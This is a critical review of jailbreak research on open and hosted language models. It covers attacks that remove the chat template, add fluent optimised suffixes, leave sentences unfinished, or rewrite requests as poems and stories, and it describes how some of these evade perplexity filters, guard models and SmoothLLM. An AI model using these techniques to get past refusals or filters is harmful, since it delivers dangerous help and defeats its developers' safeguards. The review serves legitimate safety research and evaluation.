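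The missing A is a much bigger problem. Leaving it out means assuming that safety training has no effect outside the aligned region, which is what the theory was supposed to prove. The only support for this assumption is the lemma about gradients. The same reasoning would also remove safety from most requests inside the region, because many correctly formatted requests are absent from the safety data too. The first branch nevertheless gives them full protection, so Lian and colleagues in effect assume that refusal generalises perfectly within the chat format and not at all outside it.

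The last step turns the formula into limits on risk, where the risk R(x) is the expected harmfulness of a reply on a scale from 0 to 1. Inside the aligned region,

R(x) ≤ exp( −A_min + γD_max )

and outside it,

R(x) ≥ ½ · max( 0, R_pre − γΔΩ )

A_min is the lowest alignment term, and D_max is the highest penalty. R_pre is the pretrained model's risk, Δ is an upper bound on how far training moved the weights, and Ω is the size of the regularisation gradient.

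The proof of the upper bound treats a reply's harmfulness as equal to exp(−A + γD), so whatever the training signal favours is harmless by definition. The proof also applies Jensen's inequality backwards. It requires the average of exp(−X) to be at most exp(−the average of X), but it is always at least that. For example, if X is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the first value is 0.57 and the second is 0.37. The final bound still holds because it uses the worst case, but it may be uninformative. The lowest A belongs to a harmful reply, so it could be negative, and the bound would then exceed 1, the highest possible risk.

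Lian and colleagues define the terms in the lower bound but don't derive it. They also don't explain the factor of one half or estimate any of the quantities. If γΔΩ is at least as large as R_pre, the bound is zero and rules nothing out. The bound also falls as γ rises, even though they argue that a larger γ makes a model more dangerous outside the aligned region.

As evidence for the theory, they plot the likely replies of Llama 3.1 8B to one harmful request, inside and outside the aligned region. Harmful replies are far more probable outside it. Any successful jailbreak would produce a similar plot, though they take this one to confirm each part of the theory.

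### Refusal outside the usual format

Changing only the template is a better test of the formula. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave each of 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench to four open models in each model's usual template, with no template, and in templates designed for other models. The table shows how often Llama Guard 2 judged the reply harmful.

| Model | Usual template | No template | OpenAI's template | Vicuna's template |
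|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | (usual) |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Removing the template weakened refusal on every model, so the format matters. But Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training carries over between templates. When given other models' templates, both Llama models refused almost as often as with their own, and Mistral gave fewer harmful replies than with its own. If safety training had no effect outside the usual format, an unfamiliar template should have weakened refusal about as much as removing the template did.

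Some refusal remained even without a template. About 83% of Llama 2's replies still contained a stock refusal phrase, which would be very odd for a model that had reverted to its pretrained state. Vicuna is closer to what the formula predicts, since only 9% of its replies contained such a phrase. But at least half of Vicuna's replies were neither refusals nor rated harmful by Llama Guard 2. This fits Lian and colleagues' observation that leaving the format often produces replies that make little sense.

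Lian and colleagues could respond, probably correctly, that the aligned region is wider than one template and includes other chat-like formats. But if the region includes every input on which refusal works, the formula is true by definition and cannot be used to predict where refusal will fail.

How far a prompt departs from the usual format is also a poor predictor of whether it gets past refusal. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that a trivial change to the template defeated refusal in six of eight open models. But Jiang and colleagues found that replacing the whole template had little effect on the two Llama models they tested.

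In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) offer a more specific explanation for this dependence on format. Part of the template sits between the user's request and the start of the reply. They propose that models gather information about the request there, and that refusal depends too heavily on this information. They report this pattern in a variety of safety-trained models and also use it to explain ordinary jailbreaks, which leave the template in place. If they are right, removing the template removes the place where refusal is usually determined. This should weaken refusal by an amount that varies between models, which is roughly what Jiang and colleagues found.

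### Results on 23 open models

Lian and colleagues tested their full method on 300 of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours, including 200 standalone requests and 100 that refer to an accompanying passage. The method succeeded on every behaviour for 19 of the 23 models, and its average success rate was 98.03%. The table compares some of the results with those of plain requests and two older attacks.

| Model | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | Semantic coherence inducement |
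|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 15.7% | 19.7% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5% | 46.3% | 13.3% | 98.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.8% | 43.0% | 18.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.5% | 52.0% | 21.8% | 79.0% |
| R2D2 7B | 24.5% | 10.5% | 62.3% | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 28.3% | 51.7% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | 84.5% | 90.3% | 77.5% | 100% |

The models in this average differed widely in how often they refused plain requests. Nine of the 23 complied with more than half of them, and only the four Llama models complied with fewer than 5%. The method fell short of 100% success on four models, and three of them were Llama models. On standalone requests alone, its success rate was 72% on Llama 2 13B and 71% on Llama 2 70B. These rates are still high, but they don't suggest that safety training had stopped working outside the chat format.

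"DeepSeek R1 8B" is a small Llama model that DeepSeek trained on outputs of the much larger R1, so its result is weak evidence about R1 itself. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared 32 open models and found that models distilled from R1 in this way were among the least safe, and less safe than the models they were built on. Several newer model families were far more resistant to the attacks in that study, which did not include semantic coherence inducement. Lian and colleagues emphasise how well R2D2, a model with special safety training from the HarmBench project, resisted older attacks. But their own table shows that TAP, an older attack that also uses fluent prompts, succeeded against it on 77% of behaviours.

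It seems likely that the same classifier decided when to stop each search and scored the final result. Lian and colleagues do not identify the judge that stopped the searches, but they used HarmBench's classifier, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B, for the final scores. It gave nineteen perfect scores on 300 behaviours each, which means it classified the results of all 5,700 searches as successful. Two different judges would almost certainly have given different verdicts on some of those results, unless the one that stopped the searches was much stricter.

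If so, the search could succeed by finding the classifier's mistakes, the same risk as in the ReG-QA study. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies at random, 20 attempts at one request would produce at least one false success 64% of the time. Lian and colleagues withheld their operational settings to make misuse harder, so readers cannot tell how many attempts a typical success took. Human labels on a sample of the final replies would have helped, but they report none.

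The comparison with other attacks is also weaker than it looks. There are twice as many standalone behaviours as contextual ones, so the overall rate should give the standalone rate twice the weight. Lian and colleagues weighted the rates this way for their own method on all 23 models, but for the older attacks only on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek R1 8B. On the other 21 models, the overall figure for the older attacks is a plain average of the two rates. The most likely explanation is that they copied those figures from earlier published results and ran the older attacks only on the two newest models. The error in the averages is small and sometimes makes the older attacks look more successful than they were. For instance, GCG's overall rate on Llama 2 70B is given as 52.0% but should be 46.7%.

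More importantly, the study doesn't specify whether the older attacks had to work inside the chat template. If they did, only the new method was free to change the format. Jiang and colleagues found that removing the template also raised GCG's success rate on Llama 2, from 33% to 51%. Some of the apparent advantage of semantic coherence inducement could therefore come from this freedom, which would help many attacks.

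### Separating format from coherence

Lian and colleagues do not report what happens when they remove the template without the coherence step, so we cannot tell from their results how much each part contributes. Jiang and colleagues found that removing the template from Llama 2 7B produced harmful replies to 12.7% of instructions. Lian and colleagues' full method succeeded on 98.7% of behaviours with the same model. Coherence may explain part of the difference, but so may the different test sets and judges. Repeated attempts could explain nearly all of it. If every attempt had an independent 12.7% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 93% of the time.

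*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) provides better evidence by studying harmful questions that run on into an unfinished sentence. Some of the prompts that Lian and colleagues describe are similarly unfinished. A language model that continues such text coherently will tend to complete the sentence, and a refusal mid-sentence would read strangely. Kim and colleagues wrote 210 harmful questions in complete and incomplete versions and tested two models with and without the chat template.

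| Model | Format | Complete question | Incomplete prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat template | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No template | 32.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | Chat template | 42.4% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | No template | 24.3% | 32.6% |

On Llama 3.1, removing the template from complete questions added 16 points, and keeping the template but leaving the sentence unfinished added less than two. Making both changes added 41 points, far more than the two separate effects combined. This supports the idea of combining a change of format with pressure to continue coherently. The changes probably interact because the template marks the end of the user's turn, so the model starts a new turn instead of finishing the user's sentence.

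Qwen3, by contrast, gave fewer harmful replies without the chat template, whether or not the question was complete. Perhaps its replies became less useful, since a muddled answer would also count as a failed attack. Leaving the chat format doesn't always make a model more dangerous, although the theory of ethical drift suggests it should. Unfinished sentences raised the rate of harmful replies in all four comparisons, though by very different amounts.

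These percentages are high partly because Kim and colleagues counted any reply with a harmfulness score above zero as a success. Averaged over the models they tested, the rate was 26.4% for complete questions and 38.4% for incomplete prompts. When they raised the threshold to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rates fell to 13.8% and 25.0%, so the gap hardly changed. Human reviewers were also stricter than the judge model. For one kind of incomplete prompt on Llama 3.1, the reviewers rated 47% of replies as successes and the judge rated 63%, but both ratings showed a clear increase over complete questions.

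The timing of refusals suggests how this works, because models often completed the harmful sentence before refusing. Kim and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity correlated with the ends of sentences. Doubling the activity of those neurons made refusals come sooner and harmful replies less common, but quadrupling it made the models start to produce unrelated text. The experiment supports a causal link between ending a sentence and being able to refuse, although it covered only two small models.

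Another result helps explain why Lian and colleagues needed coherence. Kim and colleagues also tested the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no safety training. When they gave it a complete harmful question without a template, it almost always ended its output at once, so the attack success rate was zero. It produced harmful text only when the prompt was incomplete. A model that reverts to its pretrained behaviour may therefore produce nothing harmful in reply to a bare question. For such inputs R_pre, the pretrained model's risk, could be close to zero, which would make the theory's lower bound useless.

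None of this evidence isolates the effect of fluency. Kim and colleagues tried nine kinds of unfinished prompt, all readable. Success rates varied widely across the nine, and two kinds led to fewer harmful replies than complete questions did. The continuation a prompt sets up seems to matter more than how naturally the prompt reads. A direct test would vary the coherence threshold τ while holding the format and the number of attempts fixed, but nobody appears to have done this.

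### Who can remove the template

Users of a hosted chat service normally cannot remove the template, because the provider's software adds it to their messages. Lian and colleagues ran all their tests on open-weight models, where whoever runs the model controls the raw input. That person can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, so removing the template mainly gives them an easier way to do what they could already do.

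Some providers give users this control. When Jiang and colleagues did their study, they could alter the template through the interface for GPT-3.5, but not through those for Gemini and Claude. Removing the template raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful replies from 6.3% to 76.9%. In 2026, Li and colleagues found that some hosted services still offered plain text completion or let users set the beginning of the model's reply, and warned that both features carry risks.

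Anyone can send an incomplete prompt, but these prompts seem less effective on hosted models. When Kim and colleagues tried them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the average harmfulness score stayed below 0.1 for every kind of prompt. They could not test other closed models properly because the interfaces' safety controls often cut the output short.

Template dependence can also make a model less safe without an attacker. Developers who build on an open model have to apply its template themselves, and *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* notes that the correct format is often poorly documented. A small formatting error could weaken the model's refusals without anyone noticing.

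### Retraining on the missing formats

Lian and colleagues argue that more safety data cannot solve the problem because it will always cover less than pretraining does, but evidence suggests that it can in the specific case of a missing template. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna on examples in altered formats, and the rate of harmful replies without a template fell from 40.4% to 2.6% after five passes through the data and to zero after 20. Two defences that did not retrain the model on these formats did much worse. A system prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly left the rate at 16.3%, and a method that steers the model away from harmful words as it writes left it at 55.0%, higher than with no defence.

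After 20 passes of retraining, Vicuna's conversation score on MT-Bench had fallen from 6.28 to 6.02, which Jiang and colleagues call a significant loss. They also drew the training and test examples from the same set of altered formats, so the experiment does not show whether the protection extends to formats outside that set.

Retraining was much less successful for incomplete prompts. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse 1,000 unfinished harmful requests of three kinds. The model became clearly more resistant to one kind, but its responses to the other two barely changed. Most kinds of incomplete prompt that were absent from training became slightly more effective as attacks. The same training on Qwen3 4B increased harmful output, perhaps because that model usually reinterprets a dangerous request in a safe way instead of refusing. Patching a template gap means teaching a model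 to refuse in one more format, but an unfinished sentence can take countless forms, and refusing in the middle of one conflicts with what the model learned about continuing text.

Leong and colleagues suggest changing the mechanism instead of adding formats one at a time. They report that detaching a model's safety decision from the template region is a promising way to reduce its vulnerability to jailbreaks, including those that leave the template unchanged.

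## Optimising a prompt for meaning and fluency

Semantic coherence inducement relies partly on leaving the chat format, which users of hosted services usually cannot do. Two later attacks change only the wording of the prompt. Like GCG, the token-level attack that produces nonsense suffixes, they search for text that makes a compliant reply more likely, but they also try to keep the text fluent. These aims conflict because restricting the wording leaves the search with fewer options. Semantic Representation Attack eases the conflict by counting many replies as successes. Greedy Coordinate Diffusion still targets one fixed reply but gets its candidate words from a model that writes fluently.

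### One reply or many

GCG looks for a prompt that makes the model likely to begin its reply with one fixed, agreeable opening. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) argue in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that this is the wrong goal. In one test on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model, GCG found a suffix that raised the probability of the chosen opening above 60%, but the model then finished the reply harmlessly. Further optimisation could have achieved little because the search had already nearly reached its goal.

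Geisler and colleagues instead maximise the expected harmfulness of whatever the model would write,

E[ h(y) ], with y drawn from p(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y a reply and h(y) a judge's score for that reply. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this is simply the probability of a harmful reply.

With this objective and otherwise unchanged settings, GCG's success rate roughly doubled on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Against a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, the rate rose from 2% to 50%. The new objective does not reward fluency, so this is good evidence that the fixed target had been limiting GCG's success.

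Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, also drop the fixed target. They aim at the set of all replies that share a meaning, and look for the added text x that maximises

Σ p(y | s₁, q, x, s₂), summed over every y in Y

Here q is the harmful request, Y is the set of replies that carry it out, and s₁ and s₂ are the two parts of the chat template. The template stays in place, so this attack does not depend on changing the format. A limit on perplexity keeps the text fluent.

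A larger target set helps because many prompts that fail by the old standard do get the model to comply. Suppose a compliant reply could open in 40 ways, and a prompt gives each of them a probability of 1%. A search for one opening would score the prompt at 1% and probably discard it, although the model complies 40% of the time. If more prompts count as solutions, a limit on perplexity is also less likely to exclude all of them.

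However, the formal definition is flawed because it requires every reply in the set to have a probability above some minimum δ. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so with a δ of 1% fewer than 100 replies could qualify, even though the same content can be worded in countless ways. In practice, Lian and colleagues used the yes-or-no output of HarmBench's classifier to determine which replies belong to the set, so two quite different harmful answers to a request would count as having the same meaning.

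### The coherence-convergence theorem

Lian and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Suppose that a prompt followed by one harmful reply has a perplexity below the limit. The theorem says that the model must then also give a certain minimum probability to any other reply with the same meaning:

p(y₂ | c) > δ / (D + ε)

In this formula, c is the whole prompt including the template, and δ is the probability that the perplexity limit guarantees for the first reply, y₁. D is meant to measure the distance between the two replies, and ε is a small constant. If the replies differ in length, the result covers them only up to the length of the shorter one.

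The theorem assumes that one harmful reply is reasonably likely, so it doesn't show whether fluent prompts tend to produce harmful replies. The guaranteed probability can also be tiny. A perplexity limit of 10 corresponds to an average token probability of about 10%, so a 20-token reply could have a probability as low as 10⁻²⁰.

A larger problem is that D does not measure meaning. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's own probabilities for the two replies, so the central step of the proof,

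p(y₂ | c) = p(y₁ | c) / exp(D)

is true by definition for any two texts of equal length. It would be just as true if y₂ were a refusal. A shared meaning would matter only if it made D small, which Lian and colleagues say they expect but do not prove. A model with a strong habit of opening its replies in one way may give an equivalent opening almost no probability.

The final formula doesn't follow from the proof either. The proof gives a lower bound of δ / exp(D + ε). Lian and colleagues replace the exponential with 1 + D + ε, which is reasonable when D is small, and then drop the 1 because it is negligible when D is large. No value of D justifies both steps. For example, if two replies have probabilities of 20% and 0.1%, D is about 5.3. If the perplexity limit guarantees that the first reply has a probability of at least 10%, the theorem gives a lower bound of about 1.9% for the second,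 nearly 20 times its actual probability. The bound before these simplifications is about 0.05%, which is correct but not much use.

The paper also gives examples in which a prompt optimised for one agreeable opening drew replies with other openings. These examples do not show that coherence is the reason, because there are no matching examples from incoherent prompts.

Lian and colleagues tested fluency more directly by varying the perplexity limit a hundredfold in attacks on Vicuna 13B. With 15 seconds of computing per request, the attack succeeded on 86% of requests under the strictest limit and 75% under the loosest. With four minutes, it succeeded on 95% to 96% under every limit. Fluency seems to have made the search faster without raising its eventual success rate. However, Vicuna is an easy target, and even the loosest limit ruled out very unlikely words.

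### From 89% to nearly 100%

Lian and colleagues tested the attack on 300 HarmBench behaviours and 18 open models. It succeeded 89.41% of the time on average and reached 100% on 11 models. The genetic AutoDAN of Liu and colleagues averaged 71.60%, and GCG averaged 69.79%. These averages include many models with weak safety training, and plain requests succeeded 43.36% of the time.

*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 26 open models. The new version uses a second, more permissive model as a proxy to guide the search. It averaged 99.71% on these models, compared with 84.43% for the original. The table shows the three models on which the original had done worst in 2025, with Vicuna for comparison.

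| Model | Plain request | GCG | TAP | Original version | Proxy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5% | 46.3% | 15.3% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 15.7% | 6.7% | 45.0% | 100% |
| R2D2 7B | 24.5% | 10.5% | 77.3% | 42.0% | 93.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 36.8% | 85.0% | 68.0% | 100% | 100% |

In 2025, only the two Llama models refused nearly all plain requests, and the original version of the attack that keeps the chat template failed on more than half of the behaviours with each. GCG did better on Llama 2, and TAP did much better on R2D2. Semantic coherence inducement, the same group's attack from outside the chat format, had succeeded on at least 95% of behaviours with all three models. Much of its success may therefore have come from leaving the chat format. But the size of the search also matters. When Lian and colleagues allowed the attack that keeps the template more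 attempts, it succeeded on more than 80% of behaviours with Llama 3.1.

They attribute the low rates on Llama 2 to its narrow output distribution. The model assigns high probability to very few continuations, so a search restricted to those soon runs out of candidates. The proxy has a broader distribution and provides more. If this explanation is right, the prompt only has to be fluent according to some model, not necessarily the target. That fits poorly with a theorem about the target's own probabilities. The extension also changed how the search builds up its text, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the proxy.

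A success rate of 99.71%, or 23 failures in 7,800 searches, is also more precise than the measurement behind it. The HarmBench classifier, which helped decide when a search had succeeded, agreed with human labels about 93% of the time in earlier tests, so its mistakes could easily outnumber the 23 failures. Neither paper reports human labels for the final replies. One of the successes printed in both papers is open mockery that no reader would take as sincere advice.

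### Short additions and what they do to filters

The attack adds text to the harmful request without changing it, so the original intent stays in the prompt, unlike in attacks that rewrite the request. Successful additions averaged fewer than three tokens on the ten models for which Lian and colleagues report lengths. Some of the printed additions stop in mid-sentence, so the attack may work partly because of the weakness that Kim and colleagues found with unfinished prompts.

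Such short additions give a perplexity filter almost nothing to detect. On Vicuna 7B, the attack's prompts had an average perplexity of 24, compared with 27 for the plain requests. A filter set at five times the average perplexity of plain requests had almost no effect. A filter set at the average cut the success rate on Vicuna 13B from 87% to 1%, but on Vicuna 7B the attack still succeeded 77% of the time. A filter that strict would also reject many of the plain requests, and presumably many harmless prompts.

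SmoothLLM, the defence that changes random characters, appeared to help the attacker, whose success rate was 92% without it and 96% to 100% with it. Lian and colleagues suggest that the garbled prompts fall outside the distribution that safety training covered. This is plausible, since Jain and colleagues had found that splitting prompts into unusual tokens made Vicuna comply with more plain harmful requests. But Lian and colleagues don't report how SmoothLLM affected plain requests. If typos alone weaken refusal, the added text explains less of the attack's success under SmoothLLM.

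### Transfer to closed models

The 2026 paper adds a second theorem, about transfer from a source model S to a target model T. It limits the difference between the probabilities that the two models give to a harmful meaning Φ:

| p_S(Φ | x) − p_T(Φ | x) | ≤ e(τ) + d(S, T)

The term e(τ) grows with the perplexity limit τ, and d(S, T) reflects how differently the two models approximate natural language. Lian and colleagues conclude that fluency guarantees transfer, but they don't estimate either term, and safety training is meant to change how a model responds to this kind of text. Vicuna 7B carried out 37% of the plain requests and Llama 2 7B only 1.5%, although both received the same fluent text. The right-hand side must therefore be large for at least some prompts, and for those it guarantees very little about transfer.

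The results on closed models are mixed. In 2025, fluent prompts from open models succeeded on 82.5% of standalone HarmBench requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 55.8% for transferred GCG suffixes. On GPT-4 Turbo, the fluent prompts succeeded on 20.0% and GCG's nonsense suffixes on 21.0%, so fluency brought no advantage. PAIR and TAP, which can adapt to the target's replies, reached 39.0% and 41.7% on the same model.

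On GPT-4.1, the proxy version reached 46.67%, slightly above TAP's 43.33%. On GPT-5, it reached 18.67%, compared with 1.67% for the original version, and every older attack in the comparison failed completely. Lian and colleagues partly attribute the low GPT-5 scores to a separate filter on Microsoft's Azure service, which they think stopped replies that the model had begun to write. However, the error message they print gives the prompt as the reason for the block. The filter may therefore have acted before GPT-5 wrote anything, in which case the blocked attempts don't show whether the model itself would have refused.

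### Three linked failures

Turbal and colleagues, at Princeton, start from a different diagnosis. They describe three ways in which an automated jailbreak can fail:

- The prompt is unnatural, so a filter catches it.
- The prompt has lost the original intent, so the model complies with a milder request. This is part of the jailbreak tax.
- The model simply refuses.

They argue that avoiding one failure tends to cause another. PAIR's rewriting can soften the request, and GCG's precise search produces text that filters catch. Methods that aim for both fluency and a precise target tend to be fluent but miss the target, so they succeed less often.

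Their figures support only part of this account. Besides counting successes with HarmBench's classifier, they scored replies with StrongREJECT, which rates how complete a harmful answer is from 0 to 1. On Qwen 2.5 7B, GCG succeeded on 69% of requests and PAIR on 25%, which looks like a large loss of intent for PAIR. But their average StrongREJECT scores were nearly the same, at 0.49 for GCG and 0.52 for PAIR, so whether rewriting weakened the requests evidently depends on the evaluator.

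Greedy Coordinate Diffusion is their attempt to avoid all three failures. It keeps GCG's fixed target y and adds a penalty F for unpredictable text:

L(x) = −log p(y | x) + β F(x)

The weight β sets how much fluency counts. Jain and colleagues tried nearly the same combination in 2023 and found that the search could not satisfy both aims. Turbal and colleagues use a different source of candidate words. Instead of taking them from gradients, as GCG does, they take them from a diffusion language model, which learns to restore missing words anywhere in a text from the words on both sides. Its suggestions therefore tend to fit the sentence, and the search can still choose among them word by word.

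This replaces the gradients, so the attacker does not need the target's weights. The method still needs the target's probabilities for text the attacker chooses, which a hosted service may not provide.

The diffusion model doesn't keep the text fluent by itself. When Turbal and colleagues removed the penalty, the average perplexity of prompts for Llama 3 8B rose from 78 to 949, and the success rate with a perplexity filter in place fell from 85% to 17%. The method seems to need both the penalty and good candidates. Jain and colleagues used a penalty but lacked good candidates.

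### Results on four open models

Turbal and colleagues compared their attack with six others on 48 JailbreakBench requests, allowing each attack an hour of computing. One of the six, which they call Inpainting, comes from *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025). It also uses a diffusion model, but it samples prompts that would plausibly lead to a given harmful response instead of optimising them word by word. The table shows success rates according to HarmBench's classifier and omits GBDA, an older white-box attack that never did better than GCG.

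| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 52.1% |
| GCG | 0% | 4.2% | 68.8% | 77.1% |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| PAIR | 4.2% | 20.8% | 25.0% | 41.7% |
| TAP | 6.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Inpainting | 22.9% | 29.2% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| Greedy Coordinate Diffusion | 85.4% | 70.8% | 97.9% | 100% |

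The comparison with Inpainting is the most useful, because both attacks use a diffusion model to produce plausible text. Sampling alone nearly matched the full optimisation on Qwen and Mistral, but optimisation raised the success rate by more than 40 points on the two Llama models. Precise control apparently matters mainly on models with stronger protection.

GCG's 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B is misleading. To save compute, Turbal and colleagues ran compressed versions of all the target models, and compression seems to make gradient-based attacks less effective. On the uncompressed model, GCG succeeded 25% of the time. Turbal and colleagues also acknowledge that the one-hour limit may have stopped GCG too early.

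The sample is also small, so each request changes the success rate by about two percentage points. When they ran their own attack on the full set of 98 requests, its success rate rose from 71% to 83% on Llama 3 70B and fell from 98% to 94% on Qwen. They call the two sets of results highly consistent, but a 12-point change means that modest gaps in the table are weak evidence that one attack is better than another. This objection does not apply to the large gaps on the Llama models.

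Unlike Lian and colleagues, they scored the final replies with judges that played no part in the search, which is a clear advantage. Other models chose the best prompt from several candidates. The success rate on Llama 3 8B ranged from 83% to 92% depending on how the prompt was chosen, and was 85% with a simple rule that used no strong model, so the selection step does not explain the result.

The attack made Llama 3 8B begin with the exact target opening in every run, but HarmBench's classifier counted only 85% of the replies as successful attacks. The other replies apparently opened with agreement but did not provide what the prompt requested, a weakness of fixed targets that Geisler and colleagues described. The attack had the highest StrongREJECT score on three of the four models. On Qwen, it scored 0.78, second to AutoDAN's 0.81.

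A perplexity filter strict enough to reject 10% of real user prompts blocked all of GCG's successful prompts but none of the attack's. The attack's prompts passed partly because it had already discarded candidates above the filter's threshold. An attacker who had to guess the threshold might lose some successes, but probably not many, because the prompts' average perplexities were well below it. When a guard model screened the prompts, the attack kept most of its success on all four models, while every rival attack lost most or all of its success on Qwen and Mistral.

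Turbal and colleagues did not test closed models or check whether prompts written for one model work on another. The results therefore apply to attacks on an open model or on a service that exposes enough of its probabilities.

### What fluency costs an attack

| | GCG | Semantic Representation Attack | Greedy Coordinate Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One fixed opening | Any reply that a classifier accepts as carrying out the request | One fixed opening |
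| Constraint on wording | None | A limit on perplexity | Candidates from a diffusion model and a penalty on perplexity |
| Access | Weights | Output probabilities | Output probabilities |
| Main weakness | Filters catch the nonsense text | Without a proxy, it often fails on well-protected models | The model may agree and then not comply |

Both fluent methods are based on the assumption that making a prompt more fluent usually reduces control. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off for five older attacks on ten open models. They judged fluency with a bigram model, a table of how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text. A filter based on this model accepted 99.9% of ordinary text, and they adapted each attack to pass it.

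Adapting the attacks lowered their success rates only slightly. GCG's average rate fell from 28% to 24%, and the rate for PRS, which combines random search with a written template, fell from 89% to 82%. Both adapted attacks still succeeded more often than AutoDAN (19%) and PAIR (13%), which are designed to produce readable prompts. All the models ran with a protective system prompt, which probably explains why several of these rates are lower than in other studies. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the earlier tests by Jain and colleagues had created a false sense of security.

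Their filter is lenient, though. It checks only whether neighbouring tokens commonly occur together, so a string can pass and still mean nothing as a whole. GCG's small loss under this filter therefore shows that it can get past a simple statistical check, but not that it could meet the stricter requirement of writing a prompt that a person would find meaningful.

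## Requests rewritten as poems and stories

Unlike optimising a prompt word by word, rewriting a request as a poem doesn't require computing time or access to a model's probabilities. In November 2025, Icaro Lab, which links the Italian company DEXAI with Sapienza University of Rome, reported that poems drew harmful replies from most leading models of the time. In January 2026 it reported similar results with short stories. The researchers see both results as evidence that refusal depends on the style of a request. The effect was large on most models, but the rewriting probably changed more than style, and a later experiment from the same lab suggests that milder vocabulary caused much of the effect.

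### Why verse might fall in the coverage gap

Pretraining text includes a lot of poetry, along with song lyrics and essays explaining what poems mean, so a model trained on it learns to work out the plain meaning of figurative language. Safety-training examples tend to be direct requests, because their writers usually start from a harmful act and ask for help with it. A model could therefore understand a harmful request in verse without having learned to refuse it.

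Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) state in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* that poetic prompts are abundant in pretraining and underrepresented in safety data. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and companies do not publish the safety data of their closed models. Rarity alone would not explain why poems get past refusal, because refusal often carries over to languages that are rare in safety training and might carry over to verse too.

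### The poetry study

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine companies. They wrote 20 English and Italian poems by hand that used metaphor and imagery to ask for harmful help. The topics were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control over AI. Each model received each poem once, under its provider's default safety settings. On average, 62% of the replies were harmful.

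The study has no success rate for the same 20 requests in prose, so the 62% does not show how much the verse contributed. A second experiment compared prose with verse, using 1,200 harmful prompts from MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 turned the prompts into poems, with five of the hand-written poems as examples of style. The average success rate rose about fivefold, from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse. The paper's summary mentions increases of up to 18 times, but only Qwen3 Max came close to that.

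The rate rose by 25 to 45 percentage points in each of the benchmark's 12 hazard categories, which is decent evidence that the weakness extends beyond a few topics.

Three open-weight models judged the replies, and a reply counted as harmful if at least two of them labeled it harmful. All three were also among the 25 targets, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the converted poems. Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, warns that using language models both to write prompts and to judge replies makes the results circular. He adds that outsiders cannot check the poems, which the lab withheld for safety.

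People also labelled 600 of the replies, and Bisconti and colleagues report that these labels agreed strongly with the judges' scores. But their definition of harm was broad, so a reply could count as harmful if the model engaged willingly with a harmful request, even without giving useful detail. The same judges scored the prose replies, so a bias that affected poems and prose equally would not explain the whole gap. A bias specific to poems could still explain some of it, for example if models often answered poems in a cooperative tone but said little of practical use.

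### The tales study

For the second study, Bisconti and colleagues wrote 40 short stories with harmful material embedded in them. They asked models to analyse each story using the ideas of Vladimir Propp, a folklorist who described folktales as sequences of standard plot functions. They tested the same 25 models plus Gemini 3 Pro, with the same judges. The average success rate was 71.3%, ranging from 33% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% on Qwen3 Max and Llama 4 Scout.

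Several tables are captioned as covering only the ten most successful prompts, which would inflate their figures. The caption is probably wrong for the results by provider, because those figures closely match the averages of the per-model results for all 40 tales.

A more important limitation is that Bisconti and colleagues report no control results for direct requests or ordinary fiction with the same meaning, although they predicted that the tales would succeed more often than either. Each story also supplies some of the harmful material, so a model could fail the test by repeating or tidying up what the attacker already had. The success rate does not show how much of a reply was new.

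### Differences between providers

The table gives average success rates by provider. Only the first two columns compare the same requests. The third averages the published results for individual models.

| Provider | Prose | Converted poems | Hand-written poems | Tales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 92% | 79.9% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 87% | 85.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 88% | 86.7% |
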